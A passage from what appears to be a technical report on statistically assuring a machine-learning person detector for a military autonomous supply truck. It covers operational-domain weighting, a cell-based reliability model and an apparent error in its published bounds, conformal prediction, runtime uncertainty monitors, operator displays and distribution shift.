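The share of dusk encounters is an estimate. If the army's cameras log 300 encounters and 60 are at dusk, the true share could be as high as 24% at 95% confidence, and the bound rises to 6.8%. The overall confidence also falls to 90%, because either the share or the dusk miss rate could exceed its limit. Logging more encounters takes little work, because nobody has to check whether the detector found the person.

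A log covers only past use. The next deployment may differ, and an enemy can choose when to approach. If nobody can justify the share of use assumed for each condition, the project should quote the bound for the worst condition, here 28%, or restrict the truck to conditions the project has tested properly. Conditions can also change without anyone intending it. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components*, which builds on AMLAS, gives frost and dimmer light as examples of changes that can affect performance and lead to accidents.

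A project with many conditions needs a more systematic method. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain (ODD) into situations, such as "rain, low wind, night", and estimate the failure rate separately in each. They weight each estimate by how often that situation is likely to occur.

In the simplest version, the team adds one imaginary success and one imaginary miss to each count. The truck's estimated miss rate is then 1 in 292 by day and 1 in 11 at dusk, which gives 2.1% in use. Pooling all 299 encounters instead gives 0.33%. These are best estimates, not upper bounds, and the dusk figure comes almost entirely from the imaginary miss. CUBICS shows this by reporting an uncertainty for each situation, here 0.7% by day and 18% at dusk.

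The method also handles encounters that are hard to classify. If an encounter has a 70% chance of counting as dusk, the team adds 0.7 of its result to the dusk count and 0.3 to the day count. Herd and colleagues tested the method on invented data and on an object detector trained with BDD100K, a large public set of driving images. They report that, for detecting people, the method revealed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single rate had hidden.

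The number of situations doubles with each two-valued condition. Three conditions give eight situations and ten give 1,024, so a trial of 299 encounters would leave most of the 1,024 untested. The method also multiplies the shares of separate conditions, which is valid only if the conditions are independent. If a tenth of encounters happen in fog and a fifth at dusk, multiplication gives 2% for fog at dusk, but the true share would be 10% if fog formed only at dusk. Counting how often the important combinations occur would be safer.

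### Dividing the inputs into thousands of cells

Dong and colleagues, whose hazard analysis helped to set a target earlier, take the same idea much further in a reliability model that Dstl funded. They divide the inputs themselves into small cells and estimate the probability that a random input in use is misclassified. The model has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that every input in a cell should receive the same answer. The size comes from the distance between recorded inputs that belong to different classes.
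2. Estimate the operational profile, which gives the probability that an input falls in each cell. The model uses kernel density estimation, which places a small hill of probability on every recorded input and adds the hills together.
3. Estimate how often the classifier fails in each cell by feeding it random inputs from that cell. If a cell contains recorded inputs from different classes, the model counts every input there as a failure.
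4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its probability and add the results. The uncertainties in both go into a variance, and an upper bound follows from the mean and the variance.

The model is attractive because it lets assessors test a classifier on thousands of artificial inputs between the recorded ones. A trial of 299 encounters tests 299 inputs or short sequences, whereas assessors can use the model to also test slight changes to an input.

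The result depends on seven assumptions, and those about data and labels are the hardest to defend. The recorded inputs must be a random sample from real use, so balanced training data do not qualify. The distance between classes in the recorded data must also be close to the true distance. If the recorded distance is too large, a cell can contain inputs that need different answers without anyone noticing.

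Many cells contain no recorded inputs, so nobody knows the right answer there. In those cells, the model treats the classifier's majority answer as correct, on the assumption that the classifier does better than chance in every cell. This is a serious weakness for a safety case. Suppose the data include nobody lying in long grass, and the detector always classifies such a person as a log. The model would record its cell as free of failures when the true failure rate is 100%.

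Two further assumptions simplify the calculation, namely that inputs are spread evenly within each cell and that the estimates for all the cells are independent. Independence makes the total uncertainty small, because errors in thousands of cells tend to cancel. But if the classifier has a weakness that affects many cells, or the recorded data all come from one summer, the errors point in the same direction and do not cancel.

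#### From points to pictures

This version works for points on a plane, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. Dividing each pixel's range in two would produce 2^784 cells for a small black-and-white picture with 784 pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each picture to 8 numbers for handwritten digits or 16 for small colour photographs, and estimate the profile from those numbers. They then test the classifier in small regions around a random selection of the recorded pictures.

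The last of the seven assumptions applies to this version. It is that the choice of regions is the main source of uncertainty, so doubts about the profile and about failures inside each region are negligible. The calculation also leaves out parts of the input space far from any recorded picture, which are the inputs that should most worry someone reviewing a military detector.

Dong and colleagues compared two photograph classifiers, one trained normally and one trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs. The resistant classifier made nearly twice as many errors on the test photographs (16.3% compared with 8.5%), but the model estimated a lower failure rate for it. That ranking could be right if such changes are common in use, but a project that mostly handles unaltered photographs would choose the worse classifier if it relied on the ranking.

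#### Trials on vehicles

Dong and colleagues also applied the model to an underwater vehicle in simulation and to a physical ground vehicle. The underwater vehicle follows waypoints and then docks. On the way it must recognise every object on its inspection list, avoid collisions and keep a safe distance. The pictures for the assessment came from many simulated missions.

The two vehicles show that the method can be applied to more than textbook data, and the ground vehicle is more like the supply truck. A safety case needs a comparison between the estimated failure rate and the rate counted afterwards in a long, separate period of use, so that a reviewer can check the assumptions as well as the arithmetic.

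### An inconsistency in the published bounds

The paper's arithmetic also has a problem. Its main results include three invented data sets of points on a plane, and the first is its running example. The last column below applies the paper's own formula, the mean plus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

| Data set | Test error | Mean failure rate from the model | Figure printed as the variance | Printed 97.5% bound | Bound from the formula |
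|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.80% | 0.4891% | 0.000004 | 0.4899% | about 0.88% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.8290% | 0.000014 | 0.8319% | about 1.6% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.5249% | 0.000002 | 0.5252% | about 0.80% |

Apart from rounding, the printed bounds match the mean plus 1.96 times the variance. Either the calculation left out the square root and the bounds are too low, or the column labelled as variance contains standard deviations and the bounds follow from the formula. The same rows appear in the workshop version, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), and in the accepted manuscript of the May 2023 article in ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems.

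A rough check suggests that the heading is wrong. The sparse data set has 62,500 cells and a fairly flat profile. Even if the classifier's failure rate were as uncertain as possible in every cell, this would add only about 0.000004 to the variance, compared with the printed 0.000014. The rest would have to come from uncertainty about the profile, which seems a lot. The check is not conclusive, so a project should ask the researchers before relying on the figures.

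The gap between the model's estimates and the test errors matters more. In the running example, the classifier got 1.8% of test points wrong, but both versions of the bound are below 1%. Dong and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that the classifier is robust. But if the test points are a random sample from real use, the test error estimates the same failure probability as the model, and the two should agree unless the test was very small.

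The gap is widest for the sparse data, where the test error is almost ten times the model's estimate, and narrowest for the dense data. One would expect this pattern if the model underestimates the error in cells without recorded inputs, although three data sets are too few to prove it. Including training points among the recorded inputs would also lower the estimate, since the classifier in the running example got only 0.05% of its training points wrong.

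The workshop version proposes using the model to supply the prior belief that conservative Bayesian inference needs. This would be useful because little else can justify a figure such as 90%. But an assessor who adopted the model's 97.5% confidence would need no trial to claim 95% confidence. In the running example, the assessor would accept a failure rate below one in 100 for a classifier that had failed on 1.8% of its test points. The assessor should first reduce the 97.5% to allow for doubts about the seven assumptions, but nobody has yet shown by how much. Until someone does, the truck project would do better to take its bound from the trial and use the cells to decide which encounters to stage.

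## Attaching uncertainty estimates to single outputs in operation

The detector has to attach an uncertainty estimate to each output, because a bound on the truck's miss rate can't help the truck's computer decide whether to brake for the grey shape now in front of the camera. A safety case could then claim that the truck slows down whenever the detector is likely to be wrong. This claim needs its own evidence, because most methods of estimating uncertainty don't guarantee how often their estimates are right.

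### Scores and calibration

The simplest measure of uncertainty is the detector's own score, which many detectors calculate by multiplying the estimated probability that a box contains an object by the probability of the most likely class. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, warn that this score has no statistical guarantee.

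To check calibration, engineers group outputs by score and count how many in each group were right. If only 800 of 1,000 shapes scored at about 0.9 for "person" are people, the engineers can rescale the scores using separate data.

A score can be well calibrated on average but unreliable in particular conditions. Suppose a system gave 1,000 shapes a score of 0.9 for being a person. Of these, 950 appeared by day and 50 at dusk, and 875 of the day shapes and 25 of the dusk shapes were people. The total is 900, as it should be for a score of 0.9, but only half of the dusk shapes were people. High scores are also as hard to verify as low failure rates. A score of 0.999 implies one error in 1,000, and confirming at 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher takes 2,995 outputs with scores that high, all of them correct.

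Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to find the four corners of a runway and give a standard deviation for each coordinate. On 1,261 validation images, the typical standard deviation was about one pixel, and the network was well calibrated, though slightly overconfident. They suggest widening every standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use. This corrects the calibration on the validation images but does not guarantee it on others, and they warn that the network may give confident but severely wrong answers in unfamiliar scenes.

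### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task, for example from different random starting points. The truck's computer would run all of them on each image, then use the average of their scores as the answer and the spread as a measure of uncertainty.

Suppose five detectors all give a shape a score of 0.6. The scores all indicate that the image is ambiguous, and more training data would probably not help. The average reflects this chance variation. If the detectors instead give 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, the average is still 0.6, but the spread reflects a lack of knowledge. It suggests that the training data did not establish how to classify such a shape.

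A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. In principle, it averages the answers from every possible set of weights, weighting each by how well that set fits the training data. Nobody can do this exactly for a large network, so engineers use approximations. A common one is dropout, which runs the network several times on the same image with different random parts switched off each time.

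Neither method guarantees how often the answer will be right. If no training picture shows a soldier under a camouflage net, all five detectors may classify the soldier as a bush. Both methods also need more computing, which matters on a small vehicle. They can still be better than a raw score. *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems Using Deep Ensembles* applies an ensemble to cameras used to detect hostile drones, where ordinary classifiers are often overconfident and birds easily cause false alarms.

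### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning is designed to get the same information from one run of a single network. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and one is added to each amount. A class's probability is its adjusted amount divided by the total of the adjusted amounts, and the uncertainty is the number of classes divided by that total.

With three classes (person, deer and bush), evidence of 27, 0 and 0 becomes 28, 1 and 1 when one is added to each. The probability of a person is 28/30, or 93%, and the uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the total, 3/30, or 10%. Evidence of 9, 9 and 9 gives each class a probability of one third because the evidence conflicts, but the uncertainty is still 10% because there is just as much of it. With no evidence, each probability is again one third, but the uncertainty is 100%.

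Defence laboratories have supported this approach because it is fast and could warn a commander when a classifier receives a new kind of input. DAIS, a British and American defence research programme, developed it with the US Army Research Laboratory and Cardiff University. According to DAIS's *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, the method can detect unfamiliar inputs, and accuracy rises when the system defers highly uncertain decisions. The tests used simulated and academic data, and DAIS says further work needs relevant military data sets.

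The theory behind the uncertainty figure is weak. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that many evidential deep learning methods train the network towards a fixed amount of evidence, which depends on a setting the developers choose. If the setting is 0.01, the target for an obvious person is 100 units of evidence, and the uncertainty is 3/103, or 3%. If it is 0.1, the target is 10 units and the uncertainty is 23%. Neither figure depends on the size of the training set. In their experiments, the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved.

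*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes these measures as relative rather than absolute. An uncertainty of 3% may be better than 23% from the same network, but neither figure is an error rate. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that the network also can't learn from training examples for which it has no evidence, although it needs those examples most.

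Shen and colleagues conclude that the methods detect unfamiliar inputs better than they measure uncertainty. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) also treats the methods as a heuristic. A safety case could use evidential uncertainty to trigger a slower speed if trials showed that the trigger worked, but it should not present the percentage as a probability of error.

### Conformal prediction with 500 examples

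Conformal prediction builds prediction sets from the scores of any of the models above, and it does come with a guarantee about how often they contain the true answer. For the truck's classifier and a 5% error rate, the steps are:

1. Collect 500 labelled examples from the conditions of use, which the developers have not used for training.
2. Give each example a score of one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct class. A high score means the model did badly.
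3. Sort the scores and take the 476th smallest as the threshold, because 95% of 501 is 475.95, which rounds up to 476. Suppose that this score is 0.90.
4. For each new image, include every class whose score is at most 0.90, which means every class with a probability of at least 0.10.

If the model gives a new shape a 70% probability of being a person, 25% of being a deer and 5% of being a bush, the set is "person or deer". If it gives 97% for a person, the set contains only "person".

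The guarantee depends on the new example coming from the same source as the other 500. Its score for the correct class is then equally likely to have any rank among the 501, so the chance that it ranks 476th or lower is 476/501, or 95.01%. This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model will produce large sets that are of little use.

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the army might have collected. For one calibration set, the long-run coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 476 and 25, from the formula in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025). Its standard deviation is:

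√(0.95 × 0.05 / 502) ≈ 0.0097

Coverage therefore varies by about one percentage point between calibration sets, and in 47% of them it falls below 95%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends 1,000 examples for most purposes, which would reduce the variation to about 0.7 points.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only mean coverage across calibration sets. A safety case that relies on one calibration set therefore needs a stricter threshold. Taking the 484th smallest score instead of the 476th gives at least 95% coverage with 95% confidence. The calculation is the same as for a trial with 16 misses in 500 encounters. Both thresholds lose their guarantees if conditions change, as the next section explains.

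### A dangerous class hidden by the average

Prediction sets with 95% coverage overall can have much lower coverage for people. Suppose that 4% of the shapes the truck encounters are people and the rest are deer, bushes and crates. The sets could omit the label "person" for every person and still reach 95% overall if they included the correct label for 99% of everything else. A rare class has little effect on the threshold, and the model is often worst at recognising it because the training data contained few examples of it.

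Calculating a separate threshold for each class fixes this problem. It also fits the truck's safety claim better. If the truck brakes whenever the set includes "person", the share of people whose sets leave out "person" is the miss rate for the shapes the classifier examines.

Setting a separate threshold for each class requires more data. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) shows that if a class has fewer than 1/α − 1 examples, where α is the permitted error rate, its threshold is infinite. Every prediction set then includes that class, and if the class is people, the truck would brake for every shape. The last column below assumes that the army collects shapes at random and that 4% of them are people.

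| Permitted error rate for people | Minimum examples of people | Shapes to collect, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 475 |
| 1% | 99 | 2,475 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 24,975 |

The minimum number of people is enough for the average guarantee but leaves the actual coverage very uncertain. With 19 people and a 5% target error rate, there is a 14% chance that coverage will be below 90%. With 99 people and a 1% target error rate, there is a 37% chance that the truck will miss more than one person in 100. To reduce that chance to 5%, the army needs 299 people and has to set the threshold at the highest of their scores. The trial without a miss needed the same number, so conformal prediction does not avoid the earlier limits on testing.

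The truck may brake for many bushes because the threshold has to cover even the hardest to recognise of the 299 people. The army can reduce the cost of collecting examples by staging encounters, but the people in them must be typical of those the truck will meet. A separate threshold for people also doesn't protect kneeling people in particular, unless someone labels them as a separate class and collects enough examples.

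### Objects the detector never reports

A prediction set can be attached only to an output that the system produces. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) builds a set of possible classes and a range of positions for each detected object, so a person missed by the detector gets neither.

Dstl has worked on this problem for intelligence images. *Application of Conformal Prediction to Aerial and Satellite Images* (Copley, Finlay and Hiett, 2024) applies conformal risk control to the thousands of candidate boxes that a detector produces before it discards those with low scores. The method chooses how many boxes to keep so that the average share of missed objects stays below a limit. With 500 calibration images and a limit of 10%, for example, the average on those images has to be at most 9.82%, because the method allows for every object in the next image being missed.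 The guarantee assumes that the candidate boxes include every object of interest.

Copley and colleagues tested generous limits of 30% to 50% for satellite images and 10% to 30% for drone images of objects floating at sea. Some real objects had scores close to zero, so a stricter limit would mean keeping many worthless boxes. Copley and colleagues want to use the method when approving models for operational use and as part of a wider assurance framework. The method could support a claim that an analyst sees most objects, but the tested limits are far too loose for the truck.

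Military radar seems to be further behind. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, lists uncertainty estimates as a topic for future work.

In civil aviation, Zouzou and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, used conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes that detectors draw around runways. Later stages of a landing system need the whole runway inside the box, but the detectors' boxes often cut off an edge. Before enlargement, the two detectors scored 97% and 98% on the usual accuracy measure, but about 1% when the box had to enclose the entire runway. Adding an average of 7 to 12 pixels to each side raised the second score to between 53% and 57%.

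The target was for 70% of boxes to enclose the runway, and the four versions achieved 74% to 77%. They exceeded it mainly because the method cautiously divides the permitted 30% error equally among the four sides. A 95% target would leave only 1.25% for each side and require larger boxes. The guarantee covers only runways that the detector found, so a safety case would need separate evidence about those it missed.

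### Using doubt to slow or stop the truck

The obvious way for the truck to use an uncertainty estimate is to slow down when uncertainty is moderate, and to stop and then call a remote operator when it is high. It should stop before calling because, at 15 km/h, it would travel about 42 metres for every ten seconds the operator spent working out what was happening.

The safety case then needs evidence about the rate of missed alarms, where the detector is wrong but the estimate stays below the trigger, and the rate of false alarms, where the truck slows or stops unnecessarily.

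Missed alarms are hard to measure because the army can observe one only when the detector fails. To show with 95% confidence that the trigger catches at least 90% of failures, the army needs 29 failures that all set off the trigger. If the detector misses one person in 100, collecting 29 failures would take about 2,900 encounters. Staged failures would be quicker to collect, but the trigger may catch them more easily than real ones.

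False alarms are much easier to count because any hour of ordinary driving provides data, but even a low rate can be a serious problem. If the truck checks for doubt every second and one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm, it will stop 3.6 times an hour. At the detector's target rate of one missed person in 1,000 hours, there would be about 3,600 false alarms for every missed person.

Conformal prediction can limit either false alarms or missed alarms, depending on which examples engineers use for calibration. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) uses a chosen false-alarm rate to set the threshold for flagging unfamiliar inputs. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) instead calibrate on dangerous cases to limit missed alarms. Two of them work for the US Air Force and its academy.

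One study tested a monitor that is designed to warn a test pilot to abandon a manoeuvre 0.25 seconds before the aircraft exceeds a limit on sideways acceleration. The study calibrated the monitor on 50 simulated manoeuvres that became unsafe, and repeated this with ten sets of data. The missed-alarm rate stayed within the chosen limit, as the theory predicts, and the study measured false alarms separately. With 50 examples, the strictest limit the method can guarantee is one missed alarm in 51, or about 2%. The study involved no pilots, and a quarter of a second is probably too short for a person to notice a warning and act on it.

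### Checking a runway against its known shape

A trigger that depends only on the network's own uncertainty estimate can fail when that estimate is low for a wrong output. Valentin and colleagues therefore added a check based on the known real-world positions of the runway's corners. The software finds the aircraft position that best fits where the network located the corners in the image. If the expected and detected corner locations still differ greatly, at least one detected corner is probably wrong and the system rejects the image.

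This check is adapted from satellite navigation, where receivers compare signals to find a faulty satellite. A simulated fault that moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres produced results clearly separate from the normal ones. The check works less well when errors in the corners are related. If all the corners move together in a way that fits another possible aircraft position, the check does not detect the error.

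The check also depends on calibration, because it divides each difference by the predicted standard deviation. If the standard deviations are too small, the check raises too many alarms, and if they are too large, it misses faults. With standard deviations 20% larger, for example, a fault would have to be 20% larger to produce the same result. This contradicts Valentin and colleagues' claim that slight underconfidence keeps the check more sensitive.

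*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calculates how far off the aircraft's estimated position could be after the image passes the check. This "protection level" is the sum of an allowance for ordinary noise and an allowance for the worst fault that could escape detection. If it exceeds the largest error the landing can tolerate, the system signals that it is unavailable and the aircraft uses other instruments.

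In a simulated approach one kilometre from the runway, the protection level for distance along the runway was more than 400 metres with four corners and less than 26 metres with 30 reference points. If a landing could tolerate an error of 50 metres, the four-corner system would be unavailable. A safety case needs bounds that can show when a system is not good enough to use.

The bound still depends on an assumed fault rate. Because there are no records for neural networks like those for satellites, Bruvik and colleagues assume that each point is wrong once in 10,000 images, independently of the others. With four corners, the method can cover only one faulty corner at a time. If the faults are independent, two or more occur together only about six times in 100 million images, which is negligible against the permitted risk of one in 100,000. But a network that mistakes the far end of the runway,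 as in the earlier paper's example, gets two corners wrong at once. If this happened once in 50,000 images, the resulting risk could be twice the permitted level.

### Quantified assurance for a taxiing aircraft

In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), Asaadi, Denney and Pai linked an uncertainty estimate directly to a claim in an assurance case. They worked for the contractor KBR at a NASA site, with funding from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Their example was an uncrewed aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera on its wing.

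A neural network with about 100 layers estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a conventional controller steers. The claim is that the aircraft stays within two metres of the centreline. A separate statistical model, a dynamic Bayesian network, estimates the probability that the claim is true now and over the next two seconds.

Asaadi and colleagues used about 37,000 images from a flight simulator to build a model that estimates an aircraft's position across the runway. The model divides the possible positions into nine intervals and gives each a probability, combining the current image, the neural network's estimates, the aircraft's previous position and a check for unusual images. In one test, it gave a probability of about 95% that the aircraft was within two metres.

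The system treated the claim as false whenever the model gave at least a 30% probability that the aircraft was outside the limit. This threshold came from engineering judgement about how to balance the risk of leaving the runway against the risk of stopping too often. The system then used the result to command the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop.

The table compares the model's warnings with those from the neural network's own distance estimate. A missed departure means the aircraft was outside the limit without a warning, and a false alarm means there was a warning while it was inside. The first three rows are for a network trained on afternoon images, and the last two are for a network trained on a different set of conditions.

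| Simulated test conditions | Missed departures: network alone | Missed departures: with the model | False alarms: network alone | False alarms: with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 07:30 | 5% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Clear, 10:15 | 13% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Overcast, 07:30 | 15% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| Overcast, 12:15 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Clear, 11:45 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 2% |

In the overcast midday test, the neural network alone missed nearly every departure. The model caught nearly all of them but raised a false alarm in a fifth of the safe cases. In clear conditions at 11:45, the model missed one departure in five, which would be too many if nothing else kept the aircraft on the runway.

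Asaadi and colleagues are "cautiously optimistic" about these results. They do not report how many departures each test contained, so a reviewer can't calculate a bound from the zeros. The comparison also shows how well the 30% threshold separates safe cases from unsafe ones, but not whether the model's probabilities are calibrated. They acknowledge that the model is software that affects safety, so it needs its own evidence.

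### A safety case updated in operation

The taxiing study belongs to a wider body of work on dynamic assurance cases, which change as the system operates. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) describes an assurance case as a living document and calls for engineers of software that changes itself to keep combining old evidence with new. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) treats measuring assurance numerically as a core principle of dynamic assurance cases.

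Asaadi and colleagues separate what a computer can update from what people must update. The probability that the aircraft is within two metres changes during a mission, and the control system acts on it. The written argument exists to convince people, so engineers update it between missions at agreed points. The study covers only calculating the probability and leaves dynamic updates to later work.

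This separation would also suit the truck. A risk owner can't approve a new safety case every second, but can approve in advance what the truck does at each level of uncertainty. After each week of driving, engineers could compare the number of stops with the number predicted in the safety case. If the truck stopped twice as often as expected, they would look for a reason and might have to revise the argument. They would also need to investigate if it stopped less often than expected, since the trigger might have stopped working.

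### Whether operators use displayed uncertainty well

If the truck hands over to a person, the safety case also depends on what that person does. JSP 936 recommends uncertainty measures that users can understand, but an operator can understand a display and still make poor decisions with it.

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites experiments by Babbar and others in which advice given as a prediction set improved people's accuracy. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against drawing general conclusions about the best coverage or algorithm from a single experiment. It also suggests that coverage may matter less to people than the consequences of a wrong decision or the size of the set. For a truck operator, "person or deer" is useful because both are reasons to stop, but "person or bush" on every second image would soon be useless, even if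 the sets had perfect coverage.

This is weak evidence for a soldier who supervises trucks for hours and rarely sees a real failure. With 3,600 false alarms for every missed person, the soldier would have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false. Copley and colleagues note a similar danger for intelligence analysts, who may become frustrated with a system that produces too many false detections.

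The engineering studies do not show how these displays affect users' decisions. Asaadi and colleagues used feedback from their industrial partners to improve a display for the safety observers, but their results measure the model's performance, not the observers' decisions. Feldman and colleagues propose a display that would show a pilot a number between zero and one during an aggressive manoeuvre, but they did not test it on pilots in their study.

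An operator who sees "95%" beside a prediction set may also mistake it for the probability that this particular set is right, when it is an average over many images. For the truck, a plain instruction such as "stop and check the track" would probably be safer, with the figures available to engineers afterwards.

The army could test this by giving some operators the display and others only the video, with alarms as frequent as in real use. It should measure missed people, unnecessary stops and each operator's response time. To claim with 95% confidence that operators respond correctly to at least nine real alarms in ten, it would need 29 independent real alarms without a wrong response. The alarms should come after long periods of routine driving and involve many operators, because 29 correct responses from one alert soldier in the first hour would show very little about the rest of the unit.

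## Keeping the bound valid after deployment

The 299 clean encounters bound the miss rate of only one model, with one type of camera, in one mix of conditions. If any of these changes once the truck is in service, the bound may no longer apply, even though the trial and the arithmetic were sound.

### What changes after the trial

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in use and those in the tests. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each one stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, trace such shifts to equipment faults, changes in the environment and biased samples. On the truck, a camera mounting could work loose and blur the picture, or a winter could bring more fog than the designers expected. A biased sample causes a shift that already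 exists on the day of the trial, for example because encounters on an icy slope were too dangerous to stage.

What counts as a correct response can change too. If the army decides that the truck must also stop for working dogs, the old trial provides no bound on how often it will miss them, because nobody counted missed dogs.

Hodge and colleagues also distinguish inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD) from inputs inside it that the model never learned to handle. For a road sign detector in European cars, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may be just as unfamiliar to the model. A representative trial accounts for the rare European sign in proportion to how often drivers meet it, but provides no evidence about the Chinese sign.

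Recent tests suggest that the loss of performance can be large. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 versions of landmine detectors on images of replica mines. The detectors were trained on images from Italy, and some of the test images came from the United States. The best detector on the Italian test images had a mean average precision of 0.908. A different detector did best on the American images, with 0.799, and it still missed about a third of the mines. A project that chose its detector from the Italian results would have picked the wrong one for the American site.

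Labelling errors can account for some of an apparent shift. In the original version of these data, the codes for the two types of mine were swapped in the American images. Correcting them raised the average score of one family of detectors on those images by about 25 percentage points. An army that sees performance drop at a new base should check the new labels before concluding that the detector is at fault.

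In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added ten levels of artificial fog to videos of drones. A detector trained on clear images lost 96% of its score in the thickest fog, and most of the loss came in light to moderate fog. Adding foggy images to the training data helped at every fog level and lowered the clear-sky score by 9.1%, but the score still collapsed in thick fog. The artificial fog was thickest in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were, so real fog might do less damage. Even so, "no fog" is too vague a limit for the truck's ODD. The project needs a measurable visibility at which the truck must stop, and this may have to be well above the visibility at which a driver would call the weather foggy.

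### If 2% of encounters fall outside the ODD

Suppose that 2% of the truck's encounters happen outside the ODD and nobody knows how the detector performs there. The only safe assumption is that it misses everyone:

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100% = 2.98%

The bound is now about one in 34, so the detector does not meet its target of one in 100. More testing inside the ODD cannot fix this, because even a detector that was perfect there would have a bound of 2%. If the radar brake works as well outside the ODD as inside it, the truck could strike people at three times the permitted rate. If the 2% outside the ODD is fog, in which the brake misses one person in ten, the truck could strike people at 21 times the permitted rate.

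Even a small test outside the ODD can lower the bound considerably. If the detector found everyone in 50 encounters typical of those conditions, the limit on its miss rate there would be 5.8% instead of 100%, and the overall bound would fall to about 1.1%, at a combined confidence of at least 90%. The detector may well miss people in such a test, which would show the army a weakness it needs to know about.

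### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The truck could instead detect that it has left the ODD and stop. To bring the overall bound back to 1%, it would have to do so in 99% of encounters outside the ODD, and showing this at 95% confidence would take 299 stops in a row. It is easier to improve the bound inside the ODD. With 598 clean encounters there, that bound is 0.5%, so the truck needs to stop in only 74.5% of the outside encounters, and 11 stops in a row would show this at 95% confidence. The combined confidence is again at least 90%.

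A monitor can examine each image or compare a batch of images with the training data. Only the image-by-image check can stop the truck in time to protect the person in front of it. Batch comparisons are better at finding slow changes, such as a lens that gets dirtier each week, but they take time. If the monitor needs a week to notice a shift, ten trucks will meet about 38 people in the meantime. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares open-source tools for drone and satellite images on detection delay as well as accuracy.

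Hodge and colleagues describe several limits of these monitors. An unfamiliar object can share its shape or texture with a familiar one, so a monitor may mistake a person lying in long grass for a log, as the detector does. A monitor sensitive enough to notice small differences may also react to harmless ones and stop the truck because of snow on the trees. One method in their review was more than 90% accurate at identifying unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones, but it used the names of the unfamiliar classes, and the army will not always have names for things it failed to foresee.

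Uncertainty estimates have similar limits. Lekhak and colleagues describe earlier work in which a network with dropout flagged unreliable classifications of explosive ordnance, including some caused by hostile inputs. That work used simulated data, and Lekhak and colleagues consider the network's performance under real shifts unresolved.

### Recalculating the bound for new conditions

When only the mix of conditions has changed, the project can reweight the old trial. Suppose the trial had 240 clean encounters by day and 60 at dusk, and the truck moves to a northern base where 60% of encounters happen at dusk. The 60 dusk encounters support an upper limit of 4.9% on the miss rate at dusk. The method in the section on expected use assumes the worst case, in which all the misses happen at dusk, so the overall bound rises from 1% to 2.9%. The army can calculate this before the move and collect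 more dusk encounters if it needs them.

Reweighting assumes that dusk at the new base is like dusk at the old one. It also needs trial encounters in every condition. If it never snowed during the trial, reweighting can't produce evidence about snow.

A project that cannot predict what will change can still allow for some change, for example by setting a limit on how much more common any kind of encounter may become. If no kind becomes more than three times as common as it was in the trial, the miss rate can at most triple, so a 1% bound becomes 3%. This is close to the result for the northern base, where dusk encounters became three times as common. To keep a 1% bound despite such a shift, the trial would need 898 encounters with no misses.

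The other option is to limit the share of encounters that may differ and add that share to the bound. With a share of 2%, a 1% bound becomes 3%. This works for rare new situations such as snow, which the first method cannot handle because they never occurred in testing and any multiple of zero is still zero. It is useless for the northern base, where 40% of encounters moved from day to dusk and the bound would be 41%.

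Neither calculation can establish that the allowance is large enough. The army can use its logs to check a limit on dusk, but it can't check a limit on features that nobody recorded. Thresholds from conformal prediction depend on the same assumption.

### When an enemy chooses the inputs

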